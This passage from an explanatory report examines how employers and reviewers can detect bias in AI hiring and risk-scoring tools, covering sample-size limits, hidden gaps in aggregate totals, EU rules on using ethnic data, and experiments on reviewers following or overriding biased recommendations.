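Groups are often unequal in size. If group B makes up a tenth of the applicants, detecting a difference between 30% and 21% takes about 184 people from group B and 1,656 from group A. An employer with 200 applicants a year would need more than nine years to get that many, and would probably have replaced the tool by then.

Bias against people with a combination of characteristics can also be missed when each characteristic is checked separately. Suppose four groups of applicants are equal in size, and the tool recommends 30% of foreign men and of women who are nationals, but 21% of foreign women and of men who are nationals. Women and men then have the same overall rate, 25.5%, and so do nationals and foreigners. An analyst who checks gender and nationality separately finds no difference, although the tool recommends foreign women much less often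 than foreign men.

The analyst could compare all four groups, but with 250 people in each, a test would miss a gap of this size about a third of the time. Adding age bands would make the groups even smaller and require more comparisons, each with its own chance of a false alarm. Twenty tests at the 5% level produce one false alarm on average even if the tool treats everyone alike.

### Missing data and the law on collecting it

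The employer can't do any of this without knowing which group each applicant belongs to. If only 40% of applicants answer the demographic question, the employer needs about 913 applicants per group to get 365 answers. Those who answer may also differ from those who don't, and a larger sample won't correct for that.

In the EU, how hard it is to compare groups depends on the characteristic. An employer can compare men with women under the general data protection rules, but it may use special category data, such as ethnic origin, only under a specific exception.

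The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties, widened one such exception. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new Article 4a of the AI Act allows the use of special category data, "on an exceptional basis", to detect and correct bias. The original Act gave a similar permission only to providers of high-risk systems. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* lists the extension among the changes affecting providers and deployers, and states that the use must be strictly necessary. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, well before the high-risk duties begin.

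The AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected with two exceptions, one of which is Article 4a, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies had asked in January for the Article 4a permission to have a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

An employer can probably argue that it needs ethnic data to measure an ethnic gap. But monitoring for patterns means repeating the comparison every month for years, and an exceptional permission may not cover that. Applicants may also decline to state their ethnicity, even if the employer has a legal basis for using the answers.

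### Totals that hide gaps by job

An analyst with complete data and large groups can still compare the wrong totals. Suppose an employer uses the tool for warehouse and office jobs.

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 (50%) | 152 of 400 (38%) | 0.76 |
| Office | 80 of 400 (20%) | 14 of 100 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Both together | 130 of 500 (26%) | 166 of 500 (33%) | 0.78 |

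Group B has the lower rate in both jobs but the higher rate overall, because most of its members applied for the warehouse job, where the tool recommends more people. An analyst who saw only the bottom row would think group A was at a disadvantage. Conversely, if group B applied mainly for jobs with low selection rates, the totals would show a gap even if the tool treated the groups alike in every job.

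Bommasani, Bana and colleagues found gaps like this in real recommendations (*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, 2026). They obtained data from pymetrics, a company whose models score applicants on how they play a set of online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Taken together, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest selection ratio is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and the company's earlier research had also found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. The researchers then tested each position separately, counting a gap only if the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and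 against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* shows how this can happen, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs, so the average looks fair.

Testing each position separately leaves fewer people in each comparison. In the warehouse and office example, the office gap is based on 14 recommendations in group B and is not statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues had the same problem on a much larger scale. About 60% of applicants had not given their race, and the researchers left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had given it. An average position received 2,404 applications, but only about 90 came from people who identified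 as Black. The researchers could test 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants.

The result also depends on how strict the test is. The 10.6% figure includes a correction for the false alarms that hundreds of tests would produce. Without that correction it is 17.6%, which Bommasani and colleagues think may be just as relevant to law enforcement, since an agency might investigate any employer with such a gap.

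The study shows disparities in the tool's recommendations, but it doesn't show bias in who got the jobs. The researchers did not know which applicants were capable or how hiring managers used the recommendations. Stanford HAI's article says that the tools "increase racial bias", but the researchers couldn't establish this without knowing whom the same employers would have chosen on their own.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Bommasani and colleagues observe that the city's guidance appears to let an auditor pool a vendor's data from several employers, which could hide the kind of gaps they found. They recommend that auditors and regulators measure adverse impact for each position.

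A single employer will miss patterns that span several employers. Of the people who applied to ten positions through the vendor pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation for any of them, which is more than the researchers would expect if the outcomes had been independent. Each employer saw only the applications it had received, so only the vendor's records could show that some applicants were never recommended.

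### What each form of supervision can find

Case review can find a mistake about one person, such as a degree the tool overlooked or an employment gap the applicant spent caring for a parent. Comparing group totals would reveal neither mistake, and it can't help someone whose group has only three members, which is too few to test. A recruiter who reads that person's file may still see that the score makes no sense.

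Pattern monitoring can find a gap between groups even when every decision behind it looks defensible. If a tool scores everyone in group B a few points too low, most of the rejections this causes will look like ordinary close calls. The totals will show the gap once there are enough applicants, but they won't show which rejected applicants should have had an interview.

Reviewing single cases and comparing many are more useful together, because the reviewer can use a pattern across cases to decide which ones to check. Suppose the analyst's comparison leads the recruiter to check only the 395 rejected applicants from group B, and all 50 unfair outputs are among them. With the same hit and false-alarm rates as before, the recruiter still finds 30 unfair outputs but flags about 35 fair ones instead of 95. Nearly half of the flags are now correct, up from 24%, and the recruiter has 605 fewer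 files to read. But nobody rechecks the rejected applicants in group A, who include 80 capable people.

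## When reviewers follow biased recommendations

Recruiters read a recommendation before they check it, and reading it may change what they think of the applicant. Automation bias leads reviewers to overlook problems that the system didn't flag and to act on wrong advice that they could have rejected. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but its size appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

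### Why agreeing is easier

People tend to give too much weight to the first figure they see, which psychologists call anchoring. Researchers can measure it by asking for an estimate before and after they show someone advice. If *I* is the person's initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate, the weight of the advice is

(*F* − *I*) / (*A* − *I*)

If a recruiter would have scored an applicant 70 but settles on 55 after seeing the tool's score of 40, the recruiter has given the tool's score a weight of 0.5.

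In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The AI's estimate influenced their final answers almost as much as their own first estimates did, and its influence grew when they had little time. In about 7% of cases, wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

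The advice still made the experts more accurate overall, which is why anchoring can hide bias. Suppose an unbiased recruiter and a tool each make random errors with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the tool also scores everyone in group B 10 points too low. If the recruiter averages the two scores, the random errors shrink to about 7 points, but the recruiter now scores group B 5 points too low. The averaged scores are still closer to the truth for both groups, so an employer that measured only accuracy would conclude that the tool had helped.

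Checking advice also takes effort, and rejecting it often takes more. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 online participants ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants said whether each figure was correct, and a randomly chosen group also had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. The extra task made them reject fewer figures, both wrong and right, so their accuracy did not fall. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

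Participants caught 82% of simple mistakes, such as swapped digits, but only 31% of mistakes that required them to understand the rules for a valid figure. A wrongful rejection is more like the harder type, because the recruiter has to work out what the result should have been. The time participants spent was unrelated to their accuracy, which is another reason to doubt that a review can be judged by its time stamps.

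Finally, a reviewer may have to justify disagreeing but not agreeing, as at the German lender whose staff needed a good reason to depart from a risk assessment. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied about 131,000 criminal cases in Kentucky, where bail judges could already learn each defendant's risk level. From June 2011, a new law also recommended release without money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". The risk calculation stayed the same, but Albright estimates that the recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the threshold for receiving it.

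Writing two words takes little effort, so the effort of giving a reason probably explains little of this. Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation can shift some of the blame to it if a defendant commits another crime after release. The results fit this explanation, but they can't fully separate the effect of the recommendation from that of having to give a reason, because the law introduced both together. Even after the increase, judges must have overruled the recommendation often, since it covered 90% of defendants and only 32% had received lenient bail before the change.

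Some studies find no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) identifies seven experiments in which experts did tasks that matched their real work. Three found much weaker evidence of automation bias than the other studies, and four found none. Many of the stronger results came from online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the decision. The main experiment on biased hiring advice also used online participants, which is a reason to be cautious about its results.

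### Biased advice about equally qualified candidates

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people pass on racial bias from an AI's hiring recommendations. It analysed 1,526 screening scenarios completed by 528 people in the United States. The scenarios covered 16 occupations, half with high pay and status, such as nurse practitioner, and half with low pay and status, such as housekeeper.

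In each scenario, the participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to choose three people for interview. Two candidates were White, and two belonged to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Their names and membership of student and cultural associations indicated their race. These four had similar work histories, which a separate set of participants had rated for quality. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any scenario in which a participant chose him.

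Each participant screened candidates four times, first without advice and then with three kinds of simulated recommendation in random order:

- Neutral advice recommended one candidate from each of the two groups.
- Moderately biased advice favoured one group about as often as three real language models had when the researchers used them to rank résumés, or favoured the other group equally often.
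- Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

Participants who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. Wilson and colleagues therefore recorded how often White candidates got two of the three places.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | High-status jobs: participants did | Low-status jobs: advice favoured White candidates | Low-status jobs: participants did |
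|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, towards White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, towards the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, towards White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, towards the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant preference for either group when they received no advice or neutral advice. When the advice was severely biased, they favoured the same group as the AI in 85% to 91% of scenarios. These rates are significantly below 100%, so participants resisted a little, but their choices in every severe condition still differed significantly from those made with no advice or neutral advice.

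With moderate bias, participants' choices did not differ significantly from the advice, and the largest difference was six percentage points. The evidence that moderate bias changed their behaviour is somewhat weaker than for severe bias, because three of the eight comparisons with no advice or neutral advice were not significant. In all eight, however, choices shifted towards the AI's preference.

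The 90% figure is the share of scenarios (*P*) in which White candidates got two places, not their share of the interviews. A White candidate's chance of an interview was (1 + *P*)/2 and another candidate's was (2 − *P*)/2. For high-status jobs with severe bias towards White candidates, these chances were 95% and 55%, a selection ratio of 0.58. If participants had always followed the AI, the ratio would have been 0.50, because they had to choose a third person whom the AI hadn't recommended. Moderate bias, which is a realistic level, lowered the ratio from 0.99 without advice to 0.71, below the four-fifths threshold.

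The four qualified candidates were about equally good, so participants could follow the advice without choosing a worse candidate. This makes the experiment strong evidence about close calls, where much of a tool's bias may take effect, but it can't show that a recruiter would reject a clearly better candidate on a tool's advice. Participants also saw biased advice only twice, so they had almost no chance to notice a pattern.

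### What changed the effect

Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the candidates, and others took it afterwards. The test measured how quickly they sorted words or pictures into paired categories of race and social status. Some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Participants who took the test first made about 13% more choices that went against common stereotypes than those who took it afterwards. For example, they chose Black and Hispanic candidates more often for high-status jobs.

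A University of Washington press release describes this as a 13% drop in bias, which overstates the result. The order of the tasks significantly changed how participants treated high-status jobs compared with low-status ones, but no individual comparison was significant, so the 13% is only a trend. The significant effect also did not depend on which advice participants saw, so it does not show that the test helped anyone resist the AI. If a tool already favoured Black candidates for high-status jobs, a shift towards choosing them more often would add to that bias.

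People's scores on the association test did not help predict their decisions, nor did their stated beliefs about race and status, their hiring experience or their familiarity with AI in hiring. An employer probably can't solve the problem just by choosing reviewers who seem unprejudiced. The result for hiring experience is less informative, because participants most often reported having little.

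People who considered the advice good or important tended to make more biased decisions, but a low opinion of it gave only partial protection. Among participants who called the advice unimportant, severe bias shifted choices from the no-advice baseline by an average of only 4 percentage points when it matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it ran against them. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people are better at noticing a familiar kind of bias. This analysis was exploratory, but the suggestion is plausible, and it would mean that reviewers are least prepared for bias that arises from a peculiarity of the tool.

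The experiment has other limits. The researchers simulated the advice and gave simple recommendations, whereas many real tools also give scores. They included only male candidates, so the results do not cover gender bias or bias against women of a particular race. Participants had no job at stake, and in 15% of the original 2,300 scenarios they chose the unqualified candidate. Professionals may be more attentive. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment on hiring and lending, they followed the advice less closely.

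### Teachers and a wrong grade

Professionals can defer to an AI even when the correct answer is easy to find. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a piece of student work in their own subject. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Every teacher also saw a score of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI.

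The score was always 5, but the student deserved 8 in the harsh version, with four correct answers, and 2 in the lenient version, with one correct answer. Teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers called its distance from the fair grade the "grading fairness gap". A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3 points.

When the score was too harsh, the average gap was 1.39 points if teachers thought the score came from a colleague and 1.59 points, about 14% more, if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%.

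The label accounts for only a small part of the remaining error. Even with a checklist and a score from a human colleague, teachers left a gap of nearly 1.4 points out of a possible 3. The researchers report that teachers anchored strongly on the score they saw, whatever its source. No group graded the work without seeing a score, so the experiment cannot show exactly how much of the gap anchoring caused.

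When the score was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points with the human label and 1.81 with the AI label, which is not a significant difference. The confidence interval for the AI label's effect runs from a reduction of 0.63 points to an increase of 0.41. That range includes an effect as large as the one for harsh scores, so this result alone does not show that the label made no difference. A separate test combining both versions found that the AI label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient scores.

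It is less clear why teachers deferred to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues argue that strictness made the AI seem competent, and that perceived ability accounts for much of the effect. But they report that teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's even when the score was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so they may partly have been justifying their grading. In an interview for Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026), Megalokonomou said that distrust had not made teachers more vigilant.

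Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The effect was significant in each of those groups but not among older, less educated or less technologically confident teachers. However, some of the confidence intervals overlap, so employers should not choose reviewers on this basis.

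The experiment tests unfair grades by varying the score and its label, and does not compare students from different groups. The result still matters for bias if a grading tool is too harsh on one group more often than another. Suppose it marks 20% of group B's work and 10% of group A's work three points too low. Before any review, group B loses 0.30 points more per student on average. If teachers leave 1.59 points of each error in place and do not change any correct grades, the difference falls to 0.16. With the 1.39-point gap found with the human label, it would fall to 0.14.

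On these assumptions, review would remove nearly half of the disparity even though the teachers deferred to the AI. That is a much better result than Wilson and colleagues found, probably because the teachers had a checklist that gave them the answer. Few recruiters have such a checklist. Goulas and colleagues note that the ambiguity and time pressure of ordinary grading could make teachers either more or less reliant on an AI.

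### Screens that invite agreement

Software can make agreeing with its recommendations the default. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group signed up for free trials as an employer. It created ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist, and two staff members applied to them repeatedly (*Technical Annex*, 2026).

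Both platforms gave each candidate an AI match score, and the layout seemed to encourage recruiters to rely on it more than on the CV. At the time, recruiters could not edit the score. On Talenteria, they could manually move a low-scoring candidate to the "accept" folder, but the score stayed on the candidate's record. Privacy International points out that a second recruiter might then think the first had made a mistake, or judge the candidate more harshly because of the score.

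The scores looked more precise than they were. On Talenteria, the same CV for the same legal job received scores from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. Privacy International later set the platform to reject anyone who scored below 6, so this variation could decide whether a candidate got an interview, although the automatic sorting was unreliable and left some low scorers unrejected. A recruiter who sees only one score cannot tell that another attempt might have produced a different one. If the recruiter gave that score half the weight in their own judgement, nearly 0.9 points of the 1.73-point range would carry over into their assessment.

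A high score can also discourage a recruiter from opening the CV. For the legal job, a CV written by ChatGPT scored higher on both platforms than the applicant's own, although it still contained placeholder text in place of the dissertation topic, which anyone reading it would have noticed. Both platforms also provided written summaries of how well each candidate matched the job, but these did not explain how the software had calculated the score, so they gave a recruiter little help in checking it.

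Talenteria (2026) replied that recruiters can now override the match score with their own, that it has updated its models and scoring, and that employers should not base decisions solely on the tool. Manatal did not respond. The override means a low score is no longer permanent, but the AI's score still appears first, so a recruiter will usually see it before forming their own view.

These tests used free trials and the CVs of two people. They are good evidence that the scores were inconsistent and that the design favoured agreement. But they did not involve recruiters making real decisions or compare groups of applicants, so they do not measure how often recruiters agree with the scores or whether the scores are biased against any group.

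AI can influence recruiters even if they never see a score. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States about their use of generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say. But they used AI to define the qualifications for a job, write the criteria for judging interviews and summarise conversations with candidates, so it had already shaped much of the information behind their decisions.

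If a summary leaves out relevant experience, the recruiter has no recommendation to override and may not realise anything is missing. Surati and colleagues relied on what recruiters remembered and chose to disclose, so their interviews show how this influence can arise but not how many hiring decisions it changes.

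## When reviewers overrule the system

A recruiter who disagrees with the tool can correct its bias or add their own. They can drop applicants the tool selected and reinstate applicants it rejected, and they may do either more often for one group than for the other. Those rates determine whether the gap between the groups narrows or widens.

### How overrides change the selection ratio

Let *s* be the share of a group that the system selects, *d* the share of those selections that the reviewer reverses, and *u* the share of the system's rejections that the reviewer reverses. The group's final selection rate is

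*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)*u*

The first term counts the people whom the system selected and the reviewer kept. The second counts those whom the system rejected and the reviewer added. Here are two invented cases:

| | System selects (*s*) | Selections reversed (*d*) | Rejections reversed (*u*) | Final rate | Ratio before and after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair system, group A | 30% | 5% | 10% | 35.5% | |
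| Fair system, group B | 30% | 20% | 5% | 27.5% | 1.00 → 0.77 |
| Biased tool, group A | 30% | 10% | 2% | 28.4% | |
| Biased tool, group B | 21% | 5% | 10% | 27.9% | 0.70 → 0.98 |

The fair system selects the same share of each group, but the recruiter drops selected applicants from group B four times as often as those from group A, and adds back rejected applicants from group B half as often. As a result, the ratio of group B's selection rate to group A's falls below the four-fifths threshold. With the biased system, the recruiter adds back one in ten rejected applicants from group B and one in fifty from group A, which nearly closes the gap in selection rates.

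With 500 applicants in each group, the recruiter overrules the fair system 90 times and the biased tool about 67 times. The totals are fairly similar, but the overrides create a disparity with the fair system and nearly remove one with the biased tool.

Overrides can also narrow a gap without favouring anyone. If *d* and *u* are the same for both groups, the difference between the final rates is

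(*s*₁ − *s*₂)(1 − *d* − *u*)

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the system's selection rates for the two groups. Suppose the recruiter reverses one in ten of the biased tool's selections and one in ten of its rejections, choosing them by lot. The gap shrinks from 9 percentage points to 7.2, and the ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.79. This recruiter has not recognised any bias, and is probably making the selection worse.

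So a narrower gap after review does not prove that reviewers spotted the bias. A wider gap is more informative. Overrides at equal rates can't widen the gap, so reviewers as a group must have overruled the system at different rates for different groups of people, though the wider gap doesn't show why.

### The Joint Research Centre's experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues designed their experiment to test both whether reviewers follow a discriminatory AI and whether they override a fair one. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were the 528 people whose results had trained the AI models. Hiring professionals chose whom to employ to add up numbers. Bankers chose whom to lend to in a game where the borrower's money tripled and the borrower decided how much to pay back.

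Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had the discriminatory ("generic") AI that favoured men and Germans. Everyone saw the six characteristics that the discriminatory AI used. Those with an AI also saw its grade for the characteristics it used and an overall grade. The researchers told them which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Most pairs differed in either gender or nationality.

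The professionals earned a bonus based on how one of their chosen applicants performed, so they had a modest reason to choose well. The bonus averaged about €6 in hiring and €4.40 in banking.

#### How much they relied on the AI

Participants hardly used the AI's advice. Even when it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the discriminatory one. The warning seems to have had little effect, since the two groups afterwards rated their AIs as equally fair.

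This cost them money. Gaudeul and colleagues compared the results of the applicants whom participants chose with the results of those whom the AI recommended:

| | Hiring: sums completed | Banking: units repaid |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59 | 109 |
| Fair AI, participants' choices | 60 | 107 |
| Fair AI, its recommendations | 61 | 115 |
| Discriminatory AI, participants' choices | 60 | 110 |
| Discriminatory AI, its recommendations | 65 | 120 |

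Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The label fits the bankers and the users of the discriminatory hiring AI, who gave up a noticeable gain. It fits the users of the fair hiring AI less well, because following every recommendation would have gained them about one extra sum. The AIs' advantage is probably also somewhat exaggerated, since they were trained on data from these same applicants.

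Without AI, the professionals chose applicants no better than chance, even though 44% of them had more than five years' experience. However, the tasks were unlike their normal work, and they had no information about the applicants that the AI did not also have.

The previous experiments had very different results. Wilson and colleagues' participants followed severely biased advice in about nine scenarios out of ten. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) suggest one reason why studies differ. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, where a correct answer exists and someone could in principle know it, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, where any forecaster makes mistakes. Predicting repayment is clearly a forecast, but so is choosing whom to interview, so the distinction can't fully explain the difference.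 Wilson and colleagues' participants also had little to lose by agreeing, because the candidates were equally qualified.

#### Gender and nationality

Without AI, both male and female participants chose women more often than comparable men. This preference disappeared with the fair AI. With the discriminatory AI, choices shifted towards men, but the two publications on the experiment differ on how far. Gaudeul and colleagues wrote in their 2024 paper that the bias against men turned into discrimination against women. In the more detailed analysis in the 2025 report, this reversal appears among male participants, while the effect among female participants is weaker.

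German participants favoured German applicants when they worked alone, while Italian participants showed no bias against Italians. The discriminatory AI made participants choose Italian applicants less often, and it changed Italian participants' choices more than German participants'. The fair AI did not change the German participants' preference for Germans, which is the experiment's clearest example of reviewers bringing in a bias that the tool did not have.

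The AI's grades for nationality influenced choices more clearly than its grades for gender, although it favoured men more strongly than it favoured Germans. People may be more alert to gender discrimination, but the experiment did not test this.

The low reliance also limited the harm that the discriminatory AI could do. If participants reverse 45% of its choices regardless of who benefits, then *d* and *u* are both 0.45, and only a tenth of the AI's gap remains. Reversing a fair AI's choices at the same rate would erase nine-tenths of any improvement it offered over the reviewers' own choices.

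#### The reviewers' own preferences

Before seeing any applicants, participants said which characteristics mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. Only 17% said gender was irrelevant, and only 10% said nationality was. Slightly more than half preferred men, so it is odd that they went on to favour women. Germans and Italians tended to prefer applicants of their own nationality.

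The more strongly someone said they preferred Italians, the more often they chose them. But this relationship was about equally strong with the fair AI, the discriminatory AI and no AI. That removes the worry that a reviewer might use accurate, neutral advice as a baseline from which to discriminate more precisely.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to favour the candidates they preferred, and followed the discriminatory AI more often when it agreed with them. Their agreement was selective, but that doesn't show they gave more weight to advice they liked. Suppose someone would choose the German applicant 60% of the time without advice, and a recommendation shifts that by five points towards the recommended applicant. They will follow a recommendation of the German 65% of the time and a recommendation of the Italian 45% of the time, although both have the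 same influence. The similar slopes in the three arms of the experiment suggest that the effects of preferences and advice added up in roughly this way.

The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the same research centre, concludes from people's equal reliance on the two AIs that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination. The results by gender and nationality support that conclusion better, because equal reliance at 55% mostly means that people ignored both AIs. The experiment also left out the employer, whose guidelines the interviewed professionals deferred to.

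### Selective responses to advice

Other experiments provide more direct evidence that people treat the same advice differently depending on whom it concerns. In 2019, Green and Chen asked online participants to predict defendants' risk with the help of an algorithm. According to *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (2022), participants adjusted the algorithm's estimates upwards, on average, for Black defendants and downwards for white ones. This happened in every version of the experiment. The disparity was smallest when participants gave their own estimate first and could revise it after seeing the algorithm's.

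The 2022 paper repeated that version and added others, and its results were more favourable to human judgement. In one version, a learned rule decided when to show people the algorithm's advice, and their predictions had smaller racial gaps in error rates than the algorithm's. The algorithm had the largest disparity of all, although the participants could see race and the algorithm did not use it directly.

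Participants wrongly labelled fewer Black defendants as risky than the algorithm did, but they also missed more of the Black defendants who did turn out to be a risk. Their error rates for white defendants were about the same as the algorithm's, so the gap narrowed because they made more lenient predictions about Black defendants.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) studied selective adherence in public-sector decisions in the Netherlands. Their work is often cited, including by Gaudeul and colleagues, as evidence that people give more weight to AI advice that confirms their biases. In one of their experiments, participants followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about the person's group. But they did the same when the advice came from a human expert, so the problem was not specific to AI. The pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants,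 shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm used to check childcare benefits. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination. If so, selective adherence may be easier to reduce than a fixed habit would be.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that police officers were more likely to follow an AI's recommendation when it matched their professional intuition. The advice therefore has least effect when it contradicts an officer's intuition, which is the only time a fair system could correct a biased officer. This result isn't necessarily evidence of prejudice, because an intuition can be sound.

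### Judges who saw risk scores

Some of the best-known field evidence comes from courts, and most of it is older. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, studies found that risk scores had either no effect on detention or a much smaller one than the sharp cut their supporters had expected, largely because judges varied so much in how often they followed the recommendations.

In 2011, a Kentucky reform introduced recommendations that most defendants be released without money bail. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) summarises a 2019 working paper by Albright, which found that judges' decisions were more racially unequal after the recommendations were introduced than before. The decisions were also more unequal than they would have been if judges had always followed the recommendations.

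Albright found two causes. Judges in counties with a larger white population followed the lenient recommendations more often. Individual judges also overrode recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black.

The first cause can produce a disparity even if every judge treats Black and white defendants identically. Suppose 500 Black and 500 white defendants qualify for a lenient recommendation, and they live in two counties:

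| | White defendants | Black defendants | Judge follows the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| County 1 | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| County 2 | 100 | 400 | 50% |
| Released without money bail | 370 (74%) | 280 (56%) | |

The ratio is 0.76, but nobody who watched either judge at work would see any difference in treatment. Training judges to resist their prejudices would not help here. Instead, a state would have to notice that some counties were using the tool less than others.

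The second cause looks more like selective adherence, but judges might have overridden the score partly because of facts about the cases that it left out. It is hard to say how much of the difference was bias without information on what each judge knew.

Judges can also correct mistakes in one direction more than the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a study in Maryland, where people had sometimes miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly too low and to discount those that were too high. This selectivity would reduce the disparity if a tool were too harsh on one group, but not if it were too lenient on the other, because judges would let that error stand.

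### Child welfare screening in Allegheny County

Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score from 1 to 20. The first version predicted whether, within two years, someone would report the child again or the authorities would remove the child from home. Selection here means an investigation, which may bring help but is also an intrusion, so the group with the higher rate isn't necessarily better off.

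#### Workers and a faulty score

The county discovered that some of the scores workers saw were wrong because of a technical fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards their choices matched the risk scores more closely. For the highest-risk reports, which the tool should have marked as "mandatory", the investigation rate rose from 58% to 71%.

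The workers' decisions were also better than the faulty scores. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. After these investigations, more than half of the underestimated cases received services, compared with 15% of the others. For the most serious reports, the investigation rate hardly changed even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

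Workers found it harder to overrule scores that were too high, and clearly corrected them only at the top of the scale. Reports there were labelled "mandatory", which meant that a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all the reports with this label. The rate was still 57% for reports that had the label only because of the fault, though the difference shows that workers recognised some of the errors.

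This is strong evidence from real decisions that experienced staff can overrule a wrong score for good reasons, but it is weaker evidence about bias. The fault corrupted the inputs to the score, while workers could still see the correct records on their screens. A bias that the tool had learned from those records would be much harder to notice, because the records would seem to confirm it.

#### The gap between Black and white children

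Cheng and colleagues looked at racial disparities in the tool's first two years. They compared the workers' actual decisions with a policy of letting the algorithm decide alone, which the county has never done. Under the algorithm alone, the difference between the investigation rates for Black and white children would have been 20 percentage points. With the workers' decisions it was 9 points, which was also somewhat smaller than before the tool existed.

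The researchers also observed and interviewed staff to find out how this had happened. Workers considered each report as a whole and adjusted for what they saw as the algorithm's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by a lab involved in the study, describes a worker who checked criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs. The worker said a prison term ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". If old convictions are more common among Black parents, partly because of how police and courts have treated them, ignoring such convictions narrows the racial gap even when workers aren't thinking about race.

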